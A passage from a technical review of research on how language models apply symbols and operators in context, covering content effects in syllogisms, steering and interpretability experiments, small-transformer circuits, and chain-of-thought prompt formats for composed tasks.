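The model's repeating words it has just seen could explain only some of these results. Whenever the preference flips, the winning word is the one in the inserted sentence. But in the last row, "mouse" has just appeared and becomes less likely. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the sentence weakens the link between "mouse" and letters by showing that "mouse" still has its ordinary meaning. They don't explain how the model does this.

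The test also has a more basic problem, which they acknowledge. The instruction is about how to read a word, but the blank tests which word the model writes. Someone who agrees to read "letter" as "mouse" has not agreed to call a mouse a letter, so it is unclear whether 59% is a success or whether returning to "mouse" is a mistake.

The result still matters for prompts that both explain a symbol and show it in use, because the inserted sentence works much like a demonstration. If the demonstration doesn't fit the explanation, the explanation may lose most of its effect. The explanations Xu and colleagues added could have helped so little partly because their printed explanation of the asterisk conflicts with their demonstrations.

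### Believable conclusions and valid arguments

Another way to test whether a model follows a rule is to keep the rule and change the subject matter. Logic is well suited to this because an argument's validity depends only on its form. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" has a false conclusion that follows from the premises, provided that canines exist. By contrast, "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow.

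People tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reject valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Psychologists call this a content effect. "Content" here means what the statements are about and how plausible they are, which this report calls subject matter. It doesn't refer to the input and output words that show what an operator does.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) established in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* that subject matter affects reasoning in language models much as it does in people. Their preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), describes three tasks. On simple inferences between sentences, subject matter had a fairly modest influence on both models and people. On syllogisms, arguments with two premises like those above, believable conclusions biased both. On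 the third task, a well-known puzzle about how to test an if-then rule, both did better when the rule was realistic than when it was abstract. These were early language models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect in ten newer open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. They used 1,280 syllogisms that cover all 64 combinations of premises in traditional logic, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. For valid arguments, they subtracted accuracy on implausible conclusions from accuracy on plausible ones. For invalid arguments, they did the reverse. The average of the two differences is the content effect:

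CE = ½ [(A_valid, plausible − A_valid, implausible) + (A_invalid, implausible − A_invalid, plausible)].

A score of 0 means that plausibility makes no difference on average, and a score of 1 means that it completely determines the model's judgment. Here are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-32B on the test items, in percent:

| Argument | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100 | 99 |
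| Valid, implausible conclusion | 61 | 93 |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 68 | 87 |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 98 | 100 |

The content effect was 0.35 when the model answered directly and about 0.10 when it reasoned in writing first. In Qwen3-14B, which was trained to produce long reasoning, the effect fell from 0.21 to less than 0.02.

Overall accuracy can hide this kind of bias. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition whose organisers therefore divided accuracy on 960 syllogisms by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE measures how much plausibility affected an entry's answers. An entry kept its full accuracy only if CE was zero.

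### Why plausibility interferes

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in the models' internal vectors. They averaged the vectors for arguments that a model judged valid and subtracted the average for those it judged invalid:

v_validity = μ_valid − μ_invalid.

This difference gives a direction that corresponds to the model's own judgment of validity. The same method, applied to single statements that the model judged true or false, gives a plausibility direction. The cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated, was about 0.5 to 0.6 in the two main models. For comparison, the validity direction's similarity to the directions for two unrelated judgments, one of them whether a request is harmful, was between −0.17 and 0.13.

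The overlap also affects answers. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in some of the later layers often reversed a model's judgment of whether an argument was valid, and using the validity direction could reverse its judgment of whether a statement was true. Across models and prompts, the content effect was about 0.06 higher for each 0.1 increase in similarity between the two directions, and about 0.19 higher when models answered directly instead of reasoning in writing.

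The overlap between the validity and plausibility directions can't fully explain the bias, because written reasoning reduced the bias without making the directions significantly less similar. The model presumably reaches its verdict differently after reasoning, even though it still represents validity and plausibility in much the same way.

Adding a vector that represents the difference between the validity task and the plausibility task also reduced the bias. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. These figures imply that the model improved on arguments where plausibility and validity conflict but got worse on those where they agree, falling from about 99% to roughly 86%.

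Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got larger gains with a more elaborate method. They paired each syllogism with an abstract version, turning "All flowers need water" into "All X need Y". Small added networks learned to predict the vectors that the main model would have for an abstract version, and the researchers blended these predictions into its processing of the original. They scored six open models with 7 to 14 billion weights by

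accuracy × (1 − bias),

where the bias is the gap in accuracy between arguments whose plausibility agrees with their validity and arguments where the two conflict. The average score on English syllogisms rose from 58.1 to 97.0. Written reasoning raised it only to 72.0.

With the added networks, all six models did better on ordinary English syllogisms than they had done on abstract ones without the networks, by 4% to 17%. The method must therefore do more than keep the subject matter from interfering with the models' abstract reasoning. The added networks were trained on examples grouped by validity, and the data contain only 24 logical forms, so the networks may have partly learned which forms are valid and supplied the answer to the main model. Testing them on forms absent from their training data would help settle this.

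The two groups also disagree about how much written reasoning helps. To compare their figures for Qwen3-14B, we can apply the formula of Maraia and colleagues to the results of Bertolazzi and colleagues. Direct answers then score about 68 in one experiment and 72 in the other, while answers after written reasoning score 95 and 83. Both groups seem to have used the same model, so the difference probably comes from the prompts, the syllogisms or how much the model wrote.

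### More reasoning steps

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, varied the amount of reasoning directly. They used a simpler rule than those in syllogisms: if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C. In each prompt, they ranked eleven items by giving the ten comparisons between neighbours, then asked about two items that were either neighbours or further apart. Some rankings matched the real world and others reversed it. For instance, a reversed ranking of animals by weight might make a mouse heavier than a dog and a dog heavier than a horse, which implies that the mouse is heavier than the horse. They instructed the model to use only the comparisons given.

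One study tested 22 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on five rankings, including countries by population and animals by body mass. When the models answered without reasoning first, they were more accurate on the true ranking than on the reversed one in 81 of the 110 combinations of model and ranking. Reasoning improved accuracy on the reversed ranking in 98 of the 110. Models generally needed more reasoning when the two items were further apart in the ranking, which would be expected if they worked through the comparisons one at a time.

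People showed a similar pattern. Among 99 volunteers who compared animals by weight, those who saw the true order did better when the animals were further apart in the order, while those who saw shuffled orders did worse and took longer. Knowledge of animals gives a quick answer when the difference in weight is large, but following a chain of statements takes more steps.

Russin and colleagues also disrupted the two ways of answering separately in one model, Qwen3-32B. Erasing the direction that represents an item's real-world rank hurt the model's answers from memory, but not its answers after reasoning. Disabling 32 of its 4,096 attention heads hurt its answers after reasoning, but not those from memory. This makes it plausible that a model can have both a strong tendency to answer from memory and a working procedure for following the prompt, and that the amount of reasoning it does determines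 which one it uses.

However, reasoning doesn't always overcome old associations. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on standard programs by 46 points but didn't help with exchanged operators. One possible reason is that a model has to read each `+` correctly while it reasons, so the old meaning can interfere at every step. In a ranking task, by contrast, the sign for "greater than" keeps its meaning, and only the facts are unfamiliar.

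### Seeing a symbol and being told to use it

A model that responds to symbols merely because they are present should respond similarly whatever the prompt asks it to do with them. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented languages. They collected 50 outputs per task from each of GPT-4o, OLMo, a base version of Llama 3 without instruction training, and Qwen3 with and without its reasoning mode. The prompts described the rules in English and gave no sample outputs to copy.

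One prompt asked for an ordinary story. A second listed pairs of letters that are rare in English but still asked for an ordinary story. A third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. These are the median shares of rare pairs among all the letter pairs in the story, after the researchers had removed any surrounding text:

| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, ordinary story | Story in the new language |
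|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |

Listing the pairs in the prompt had a small effect, while instructing the models to use them had a very large one. The exception was the base Llama model, whose use of rare pairs hardly differed between the second and third prompts. The measure is lenient, because a meaningless string of listed pairs would score well, but it does show that most of these models distinguish between a symbol the prompt mentions and one it instructs them to use.

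Another task is closer to exchanging operators. Models had to translate between two invented languages that use the same verb endings for different tenses. The endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark the past, present and future in one language, but the future, past and present in the other. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. The models also had to change words, word order and family relationships, which brought the total to about 15 requirements. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, and some produced it exactly.

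A harder version replaced the letters in the output with digits and punctuation marks, so that the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 for reasoning Qwen3, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Zimmerman and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of familiar forms. But the harder version also adds a couple of requirements and gives familiar punctuation marks new roles. It therefore combines unfamiliar output with something like an exchange of operators, and the scores don't show which caused more difficulty.

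### Whether these results conflict with reliance on operators

Content effects are compatible with the conclusion of Liu and colleagues that content matters less than operators, because the two lines of research changed different things. The replacement experiment changed the operation that the composite demonstrations showed, while the logic experiments kept the rules of logic the same and changed how believable the statements were. A model could find the relevant demonstrations by matching symbols and still apply what they show less accurately when the correct output is implausible.

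The running prompt is a poor test of whether plausibility affects the model's answers, since neither Proud Poor nor Poor Proud is a claim that could be true or false. Word pairs with a customary order would make a better test. The query `Chips Fish #` should give Fish Chips, and `Fish Chips #` should give Chips Fish. If a model that has learned the swap does better on the query with the familiar output, subject matter affects how well it applies an operator, even though both queries contain the same symbol and words. No published result settles whether this happens.

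The experiments with redefined symbols bear more directly on operator reliance, but a symbol can influence the answer for two reasons. In the running prompt, the asterisk matters because it appears in other lines of the same prompt. In an exchanged program, the plus sign matters because of its meaning in the training data. A model might depend heavily on one of these and hardly at all on the other. Liu and colleagues used symbols with no relevant prior meaning, so their results are more comparable to results for rare symbols than for exchanged ones.

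The rare-symbol results are also the best evidence here that a model can combine operators it knows only from the prompt. The solved example in each prompt shows only assignment and addition, but the programs also contain loops, comparisons and other arithmetic, so copying the example would not be enough to run them. GPT-5-mini still got 94% of the short programs right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well. Both models reason before answering, and both had complete written rules, so they did not have to infer them from a few demonstrations. The operations were also familiar, so a model could translate each rare letter back into ordinary code and continue from there. It would still have to apply each symbol's stated meaning in combinations the prompt never demonstrated, which the older open models in the experiments with `*` and `#` often failed to do with just two operators.

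## Looking inside the model

A model that answers `* Rich Humble #` with Poor Proud may have learned what `#` means and failed to apply it, or it may never have retrieved the swap. Both failures produce the same output, but the model's internal vectors should differ, because they would contain information about the swap only in the first case, while the model processes the query.

Researchers can observe a model's vectors, for example by measuring where attention goes or by decoding what a vector represents. This can show that information is present, but not that the model's answer depends on it. To show that, researchers have to intervene by changing a vector partway through the computation and checking whether the answer changes.

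### Information that is present but unused

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, found a clear case of this difference in seven open models with 3 to 24 billion weights. A typical prompt says that a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, and that this is as long as the time from May 13 to a date the model must complete. The answer is July. If A, B and C are the three months and D is the answer, then, counting in a circle of twelve,

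D = C + (B − A).

The prompt never states the two-month gap, so the model has to infer it. To find where it does so, the researchers ran every combination of months and split the vector at the last token into parts. The part that belongs to A and B jointly is

h_AB = (average over all C) − μ − h_A − h_B,

where μ is the overall average and h_A and h_B are the separate contributions of A and B. They defined parts for the other two pairs in the same way.

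In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the three components was neatly arranged by the difference between its two months, but only h_AB mattered much for the answer. Subtracting h_AB around layer 15 sharply lowered accuracy, while subtracting either of the others had little effect. From about layer 18, the answer depended on a component that combines all three months. The researchers could also shift the answer by a chosen number of months by replacing the component for one difference with the component for another, so the model uses the arrangement itself.

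One of the unused differences would also have led to the right answer, because May is four months after January and July is four months after March. Someone who had only decoded the vectors could easily have concluded that the model uses this difference. Arora and colleagues found in control prompts that such arrangements can arise simply because the months appear together.

### Attention in Mistral 7B

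Liu and colleagues looked inside one of their twelve models, Mistral 7B, to see whether it processes composite queries differently from simple ones. Every prompt used the same demonstrations, ten simple ones for each operation and five composite ones, and added one of 100 simple or 100 composite queries. They took the attention output for each query at layers 15, 17 and 19, then compared all 200 outputs in pairs by cosine similarity.

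The model does badly on opposites plus swapping, where a simple query and a composite one were about as similar as two queries of the same kind. Simple and composite queries were significantly less similar on opposites plus past tense, which the model does well. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that accuracy on opposites plus swapping is low because the model fails to recognise the composition.

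That may be right, but the evidence is a correlation across two tasks in one model. Swapping rearranges words while past tense changes their form, and that difference could itself affect the attention outputs. Liu and colleagues also chose the second task because the model does well on it, so we don't know how many other tasks would not fit the pattern. Even if the pattern is general, distinct attention outputs could be a by-product of solving the task. A causal test would be to add the average difference between composite and simple outputs to the model's vectors on queries it fails, and check whether accuracy rises.

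Cosine similarity can also hide a small but important difference. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first component, even though their second components have opposite signs. All 200 outputs came from prompts with the same demonstrations, so they probably share a large component. Subtracting the average output before comparing them would make smaller differences easier to detect.

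Liu and colleagues also measured how much attention goes from the tokens of a composite query to each group of demonstrations at layers 12, 15 and 18. The composite demonstrations received more attention than the simple ones, but the amounts were of roughly the same order of magnitude. They see this as a sign that the model allocates its attention badly, but concede that it could be using the groups in different and sensible ways. I would expect a model that follows the rules to attend to the simple demonstrations too, since they show what each symbol does. The attention weights w_j measure how much the model draws from a demonstration, but not what information it draws, which depends on the vectors v_j.

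Three layers may also be too few. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) recorded how demonstrations change the output of each attention head, and replayed those changes in prompts without demonstrations. In Qwen3-4B, replaying them only at the fixed template tokens around the query gave 100% accuracy on a capitalisation task, the same as real demonstrations, but only 8% on a reversal task. Reversal accuracy rose to 39% when they also replayed the changes at the query's own tokens and in the output, compared with 44% for real demonstrations. These tasks resemble capitalising and swapping, so an average over all of a query's tokens could easily miss what matters for one of these operations.

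### Looking for the intermediate result

If a model composes in steps, the result of the first step should appear somewhere before the final answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for this intermediate result in their 18 tasks, which use no operators. Three tasks take a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, German or French. Nine tasks chain two facts, such as a landmark's country and that country's capital. Four do arithmetic, one removes a word's last letter and spells the rest backwards, and one rotates a colour's hue and names the result.

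Their compositionality gap shrank with size or reasoning in the OLMo and DeepSeek models as well as in the Llama and OpenAI models mentioned earlier. These figures cover four of the tasks, with 100 items each:

| Models | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 405B | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first | 41% | 31% |
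| GPT-4o and o4-mini, which reasons first | 49% | 18% |

The gap did not shrink between Llama 3 70B and the instruction-tuned 405B model. When the prompt also stated the task in words, such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank more steeply with model size, so part of the difficulty is probably working out the task from the demonstrations.

To study the right answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used a method called the logit lens. At the end of a language model, a matrix W turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector h from an earlier layer,

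scores = W h,

which shows what words the model is close to producing at that point. The researchers recorded the reciprocal rank of the intermediate result, which is 1 if it has the highest score, ½ if it comes second, and close to 0 if it is far down the list. Their main analysis covers Llama 3 3B and the 12 tasks on which it solved both the steps and the combination for at least ten items.

Researchers found that the model reaches right answers by two routes. When it turns "bogus" into "auténtico", the English antonym "authentic" typically becomes prominent in the middle layers before the Spanish word does. When it gives the birth year of a film's director, the year emerges without any detectable trace of the director's name. Most items fall clearly on one side, since the intermediate result's peak reciprocal rank is either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 for 82% of them. The trace differed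 even between two similar tasks, "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double".

Taking the route through f(x) was only weakly correlated with accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22). In the pooled data, the intermediate result looks clearer when the answer is right, but Khandelwal and Pavlick think this difference probably comes from the mix of tasks. Within individual tasks, the intermediate result often shows up clearly in wrong answers too, so a model can have the result of the first step available and still get the combination wrong.

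The route was much more closely related to geometry. Each input x has a vector where it enters the network, and each possible output has a vector in the matrix W. For each task, the researchers fitted a single shift t so that

vector of g(f(x)) ≈ vector of x + t,

and tested it on items they had not used for fitting. The better one shift worked for a whole task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate result, with an r² of 0.65. A plausible explanation is that training has already placed inputs and outputs so that the model can go straight from one to the other. Four other models with 3 to 13 billion weights gave values between 0.61 and 0.75.

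However, twelve tasks are few for a correlation. If I treat them as independent, the 95% interval for the r² of 0.65 runs from about 0.19 to 0.89, but three of them differ only in the language of the translation. With a different decoding method, the r² fell to 0.30. The direct route is also hard to establish, because the logit lens only finds information that the model stores in the form of its output vocabulary, and the model could store the director in another form.

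Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether the traces they found matter. They took a vector from the middle of one run and put it into another run that had the same first operation but a different second one. For example, suppose a Spanish run starts from "bogus" and a German run starts from "philosophical", whose antonym in their data is "practical". If the German run's vector carries the antonym, moving it into the Spanish run should make "práctico" more likely, even though that is neither run's own answer. On average, the measured effect was +0.20 on this kind of mixed answer, +0.24 on the German run's own answer, and −0.95 on the original Spanish answer. So the antonym does influence the result, but moving the vector mostly disrupted the original answer. In the arithmetic tasks, it may only have carried over the other run's final answer.

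The logit lens would be little use on `* Rich Humble #`, because the intermediate result is either Poor Proud or Humble Rich, and all of those words already appear in the query or the answer. Combining opposites with past tense would work better. A model could get from "buy" to "sold" through either "sell" or "bought", and finding either word with the lens would be evidence of a separate step and of the order of the operations.

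### Removing one operation from a pretrained model

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) traced how an operation gets from the demonstrations to the query. They gave Gemma 2 9B, an open model from 2024, sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3=, where the expected answer is 7. The model can already add, but it can learn the extra step of adding one only from the demonstrated answers, because no symbol marks it.

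The researchers ran the model on these prompts and on versions with ordinary sums. They then replaced the outputs of selected attention heads in the first run with those from the second. If the answer changes from 7 to 6, the heads were helping to carry the extra step. They found three groups:

- At each demonstrated answer, such as the 3 in 1+1=3, some heads attend to the equals sign just before it, where the model was preparing to answer 2. They seem to register the mismatch.
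- At the last equals sign, other heads attend to the earlier answers and pass on "add one".
- In the last two layers, a few heads appear to combine this with the ordinary sum.

With 16 demonstrations, the model got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. After the researchers replaced the outputs of six heads from the second group, it got none right and gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference. The intervention therefore removed the off-by-one step but left addition intact, so the model made the same kind of mistake as answering Poor Proud.

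Several heads each carry out part of the operation. For an input x, one head raises the score of x + 1, another lowers the score of x, and a third raises the scores of all digits above x. Ye and colleagues found similar circuits in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. These circuits are good evidence for the looser kind of induction head, which retrieves an operation instead of a token.

Every demonstration in the prompt shows the same operation, so these results don't show that the operator selects it. The same method could test this on the running prompt. An experimenter would compare ordinary swap demonstrations with ones that leave the words in place, such as `Sad Less #` with the output `Sad Less`, to find the heads that carry the swap to a simple query. They would then check those heads on `* Rich Humble #`. If the heads still carry the swap when the model answers Poor Proud, the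 model has retrieved both operations but failed to combine them. If they don't, the failure comes before the model combines the operations.

### A circuit that composes by position

Researchers can trace the whole computation in very small networks. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri did this in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) for a transformer with two layers that read the prompt and two that write the answer. They extended the analysis in *Circuit explained* (2026), where the model solves 94% of new problems.

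Each prompt defines some letters as colours and some as functions. For example:

- A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- B S D = pink blue pink
- Question: A S B

The function S returns its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so the answer is blue red blue. Because the definitions change from prompt to prompt, the model can't memorise what S does.

The circuit uses the positions of the letters in each expression. In B S D, B is in position 1 and D is in position 3.

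| Stage | What the attention heads do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unbind | Link each colour in the definition of S to the position of its letter | Pink, blue, pink becomes 3, 1, 3 |
| Rebind | Link each colour to the position of its letter in the question | Red is 1, blue is 3 |
| Produce | Go through 3, 1, 3 and copy the colour at each position | Blue, red, blue |

The model has D's position in the whole prompt, but it needs D's position within the expression B S D. The first stage finds this with two kinds of attention head. One kind copies the position of D to the word "pink", and the other copies the position of S there. Comparing the two gives D's position within the expression.

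In the second stage, the letters A and B in the colour definitions attend to their copies in the question and pick up positions 1 and 3. The words "red" and "blue" then attend to these letters and pick up the same positions. In the third stage, a head reads the first colour in the definition of S and gets position 3. The output head attends to the colour with position 3, which is blue, and copies it. The process repeats for each later word.

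To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of A and B at the start of the second stage. The output head's attention moved to the other colour, as they predicted, and accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Shuffling the positions at random didn't produce the same systematic shift. Other heads do overlapping work, so accuracy fell only partly, and removing any single head does little harm.

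The researchers also tried to tell from the model's vectors which function a prompt used, but did no better than chance. Their method could detect only linearly encoded information, but the result fits the rest of the circuit. The model can work without a summary of what S means because it can read the pattern from the definition one colour at a time.

The circuit copies a pattern of positions from an earlier line of the prompt, so it gives right answers even for arguments that line never contained. This makes following a rule harder to distinguish from copying a demonstration. A model that copied only the choice of operation from `* Dry Lie` would still leave out the swap.

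The circuit also depends on the position of the function symbol. When Tang and colleagues wrote the symbol first, as S A B instead of A S B, accuracy fell to chance, because the model had learned to treat whatever came second as the function. Each problem combines a single rearrangement with looking up colours, so the model never had to apply one function to the result of another. A second network, with three layers on each side and functions of up to five arguments, developed almost the same circuit and solved 96% of its test problems.

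### Symbols that change meaning in every sequence

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studies small transformers trained on prompts that list facts such as kc = f. The facts come from finite groups, which are finite sets with an operation that obeys certain rules, such as the hours on a clock face under addition. The researchers assigned letters to the group's elements at random in every prompt, so kc = f could be true in one prompt and false in the next.

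The main model has four layers and uses 16 letters. With enough facts in the prompt, it reached nearly perfect accuracy, even when the prompt did not contain the fact in question or its reverse. To find out how, the researchers wrote prompts that each allowed a particular strategy. These are the accuracies with 50 facts:

| Strategy for finding xy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copy the answer from an earlier xy | 100% |
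| Copy the answer from yx | 98% |
| Recognise that x or y leaves other letters unchanged, like zero in addition | 99% |
| Rule out letters that can't be the answer, as in a sudoku | 97% |
| Chain several facts together | 60% |

Chaining is the strategy closest to composition by steps. If gh = y, xg = f and fh = z, then

xy = x(gh) = (xg)h = fh = z.

The model was worst at the necessary step of feeding the result of one fact into the next. This was also the last of these abilities to develop during training.

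A single attention head does most of the copying. Moving its output from a prompt with a repeated fact into a prompt without one raised the probability of the repeated answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head also copies from the reversed product, yx, which is a mistake in groups where order matters. It promotes the letter it attends to more than 97% of the time, whether or not that letter is right. The full model can still solve problems that copying can't.

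Average accuracy on ordinary prompts would have hidden much of this, because the two kinds of copying could solve about 80% of the questions in the training data. Todd and colleagues also tested the model on eight-element groups left out of training, and it did almost perfectly. Its accuracy collapsed on operations that lack the regularities of groups. So the model learned how groups behave, whatever letters stand for their elements.

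### From small models to large ones

The small models prove that a transformer can take the meaning of a symbol from the prompt and apply it to new arguments without a special component for handling symbols. This doesn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about guarantees, which the failure on S A B illustrates well.

Results from small models can't establish that a large language model solves the running prompt in the same way. The small models were trained only on problems like those in the test, so they could succeed only by looking up symbols in the prompt. A large language model learns from ordinary text, where it rarely has to look up what an asterisk means. It also learns a great deal about words, so it can take shortcuts, such as going directly from a film to a year. Tang and colleagues leave open whether large models contain a similar circuit.

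Induction heads show that a mechanism can carry over from small networks to larger ones, and the circuits in Gemma, Mistral and Llama have a similar structure. But the heads in those circuits transmit an operation, "add one", while the small colour model had no decodable representation of its functions.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether the output is already in the prompt. If it isn't, the model has to rely on a transformation stored in its weights. If the output only rearranges what is there, the model can infer the pattern from the prompt. Unlike the tasks given to the two small models, `* Rich Humble #` requires both, because the model must get Poor and Proud from its knowledge of opposites and also swap their order.

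This combination may be what the older language models handle poorly. Mistral 7B does well on opposites plus past tense, which both rely on stored knowledge, and badly on opposites plus swapping. That is a single comparison, and the two tasks differ in other ways. A better test would compare many pairs of operations, matched for how well the model does each one alone, and then use interventions like those of Ye and colleagues to see which operation is missing.

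## Helping the model match demonstrations to steps

Simple demonstrations might do harm because the model can't tell which part of the combined task they show. If so, making this explicit in the prompt should help. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with their open models. They labelled each demonstration with its task, then used chain of thought, which means writing out intermediate results before the final answer. Finally, they expanded the chain of thought to provide step alignment, which shows the step of the combined task that each demonstration belongs to. The running prompt's demonstrations look like this in each format:

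| Format | Opposites, alone | Swap, alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `* Dry Lie` → `Wet Stand` | `Sad Less #` → `Less Sad` | `* Eager Proud #` → `Humble Listless` |
| Labels | `simple1` `* Dry Lie` → `Wet Stand` | `simple2` `Sad Less #` → `Less Sad` | `composite` `* Eager Proud #` → `Humble Listless` |
| Plain chain of thought | Same as original | Same as original | `* Eager Proud #` → `Listless Humble #` → `Humble Listless` |
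| Expanded chain of thought | `Step1: * Dry Lie, Step2: Wet Stand, Step3: ???` | `Step1: ???, Step2: Sad Less #, Step3: Less Sad` | `Step1: * Eager Proud #, Step2: Listless Humble #, Step3: Humble Listless` |

The label positions are illustrative. In the expanded format, `Step1` holds the input, so T operations need T + 1 entries. A demonstration of operation t fills entries t and t + 1, and `???` marks the others as missing.

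### Labels that name the task

Liu and colleagues also labelled the query to show that it was composite. They tested nine of their twelve models with five composite demonstrations per prompt, and averaged accuracy over all combinations and all values of k, the number of simple demonstrations per operation. They describe the improvement as 1 to 5 percent, but in their figures Llama 2 13B gained only 0.1 percentage points (from 82.1% to 82.2%) and Llama 7B gained 11.4 (from 53.4% to 64.8%). The average gain was 3.4 points.

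Accuracy still fell as k grew. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the labels separating simple demonstrations from composite ones without showing how they are related. For example, the label `simple1` doesn't indicate that taking opposites is the first step of the composite task.

The labels may also have helped only by giving the models extra symbols to match. The word `composite` appears in the query and the composite demonstrations but not in the simple ones, so a model that copies by matching symbols would give the composite demonstrations more weight. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the models learned anything about the task's structure.

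### Plain chain of thought

Plain chain of thought adds the intermediate result to the composite demonstrations and leaves the simple ones unchanged. The correct continuation of `* Rich Humble #` is `Poor Proud #`, then `Proud Poor`. The intermediate result keeps only the hash sign, so it has the same form as the swap demonstration `Sad Less #`. This should make the second step easy even for a model that copies by symbol.

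Extra simple demonstrations still lowered accuracy, however. Liu and colleagues found that the models typically wrote two steps but often performed the wrong operation in one of them. Here is the error they print, with its equivalent for the running prompt:

| | Printed error | Equivalent error in the running prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Query | `* Grow Respect #` | `* Rich Humble #` |
| Intermediate result | `Shrink Disrespect #` | `Poor Proud #` |
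| Model's final answer | `Respect Grow` | `Humble Rich` |
| Correct final answer | `Disrespect Shrink` | `Proud Poor` |

They conclude that the model performed both operations in the second step, when it should only have swapped the words. This is possible, since the opposites of Shrink and Disrespect are Grow and Respect. But the model would give the same answer if it ignored its intermediate result and swapped the words of the original query, because taking opposites twice brings back the original words. So we can't tell from this error which explanation is correct.

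Past tense plus swapping would be a better test. For the words "buy push", the intermediate result is "bought pushed". Performing both operations on that gives the correct answer, "pushed bought", because the words are already in the past tense. Swapping the original words gives "push buy". Capitalising also changes nothing when repeated, and either past tense or capitalising comes first in five of the nine combinations. If the models often repeat the first operation, this would barely affect accuracy on those five.

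### Accuracy in the three main formats

Liu and colleagues compare the formats without labels at k = 30, with two composite demonstrations per prompt. These are the average accuracies over the nine combinations, in percent:

| Model | No intermediate steps | Plain chain of thought | Expanded chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 32.6 | 42.2 | **47.5** |
| Llama 13B | 56.2 | 51.2 | **58.1** |
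| Llama 30B | 67.6 | 72.7 | **77.4** |
| Llama 65B | 63.4 | 64.0 | **75.7** |
| Llama 2 7B | **49.6** | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.7 | 65.7 | **70.4** |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8 | 77.6 | **87.2** |
| Mistral 7B | 66.1 | 64.9 | **74.3** |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2 | 77.6 | **87.5** |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2 | **92.2** | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 8B | 58.2 | 60.7 | **75.1** |
| DeepSeek-distilled 70B | 71.3 | 85.9 | **88.7** |

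Plain chain of thought raised accuracy in seven of the twelve models, although Liu and colleagues write that it may not help. The largest gains were 15.0 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 14.6 for the larger DeepSeek model. Both are newer than the five models that lost accuracy. Chain of thought could still help at every value of k without making the simple demonstrations useful.

The expanded format scored highest in ten models, with an average gain of 9.9 points over prompts without intermediate steps and 6.7 over plain chain of thought. In the other two models, it trailed the best format by a small margin. Each score comes from four runs of 846 prompts. If the repeated runs add no information, a score's standard error could be as large as 1.7 points, so Llama 3.3 70B's loss of 0.9 points relative to plain chain of thought could easily be due to chance.

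The change in slope is better evidence that the expanded format works as intended. In plots of accuracy against k, most models now did better with additional simple demonstrations, and only some smaller models still did slightly worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this remaining decline to the smaller models' limited ability to learn the operations from the simple demonstrations.

These gains depend on the prompt writer knowing which operations the task contains and which comes first. The models make better use of the simple demonstrations once someone has placed them at the right steps, but the experiment doesn't show that the models could work out the right steps themselves.

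The format may also help the model copy more reliably instead of leading it to follow rules. The opposites demonstrations have only `???` at `Step3`, so the model can fill in that step by imitating either the swap demonstrations or the composite ones. A model that copied the last transition from either kind would swap the words correctly.

Alignment is only one of the changes in this format, which also numbers every entry and gives simple and composite demonstrations the same layout. A useful control, which Liu and colleagues did not run, would put the simple demonstrations at the wrong steps:

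| Demonstration | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | `Step1: * Dry Lie, Step2: Wet Stand, Step3: ???` | `Step1: ???, Step2: * Dry Lie, Step3: Wet Stand` |
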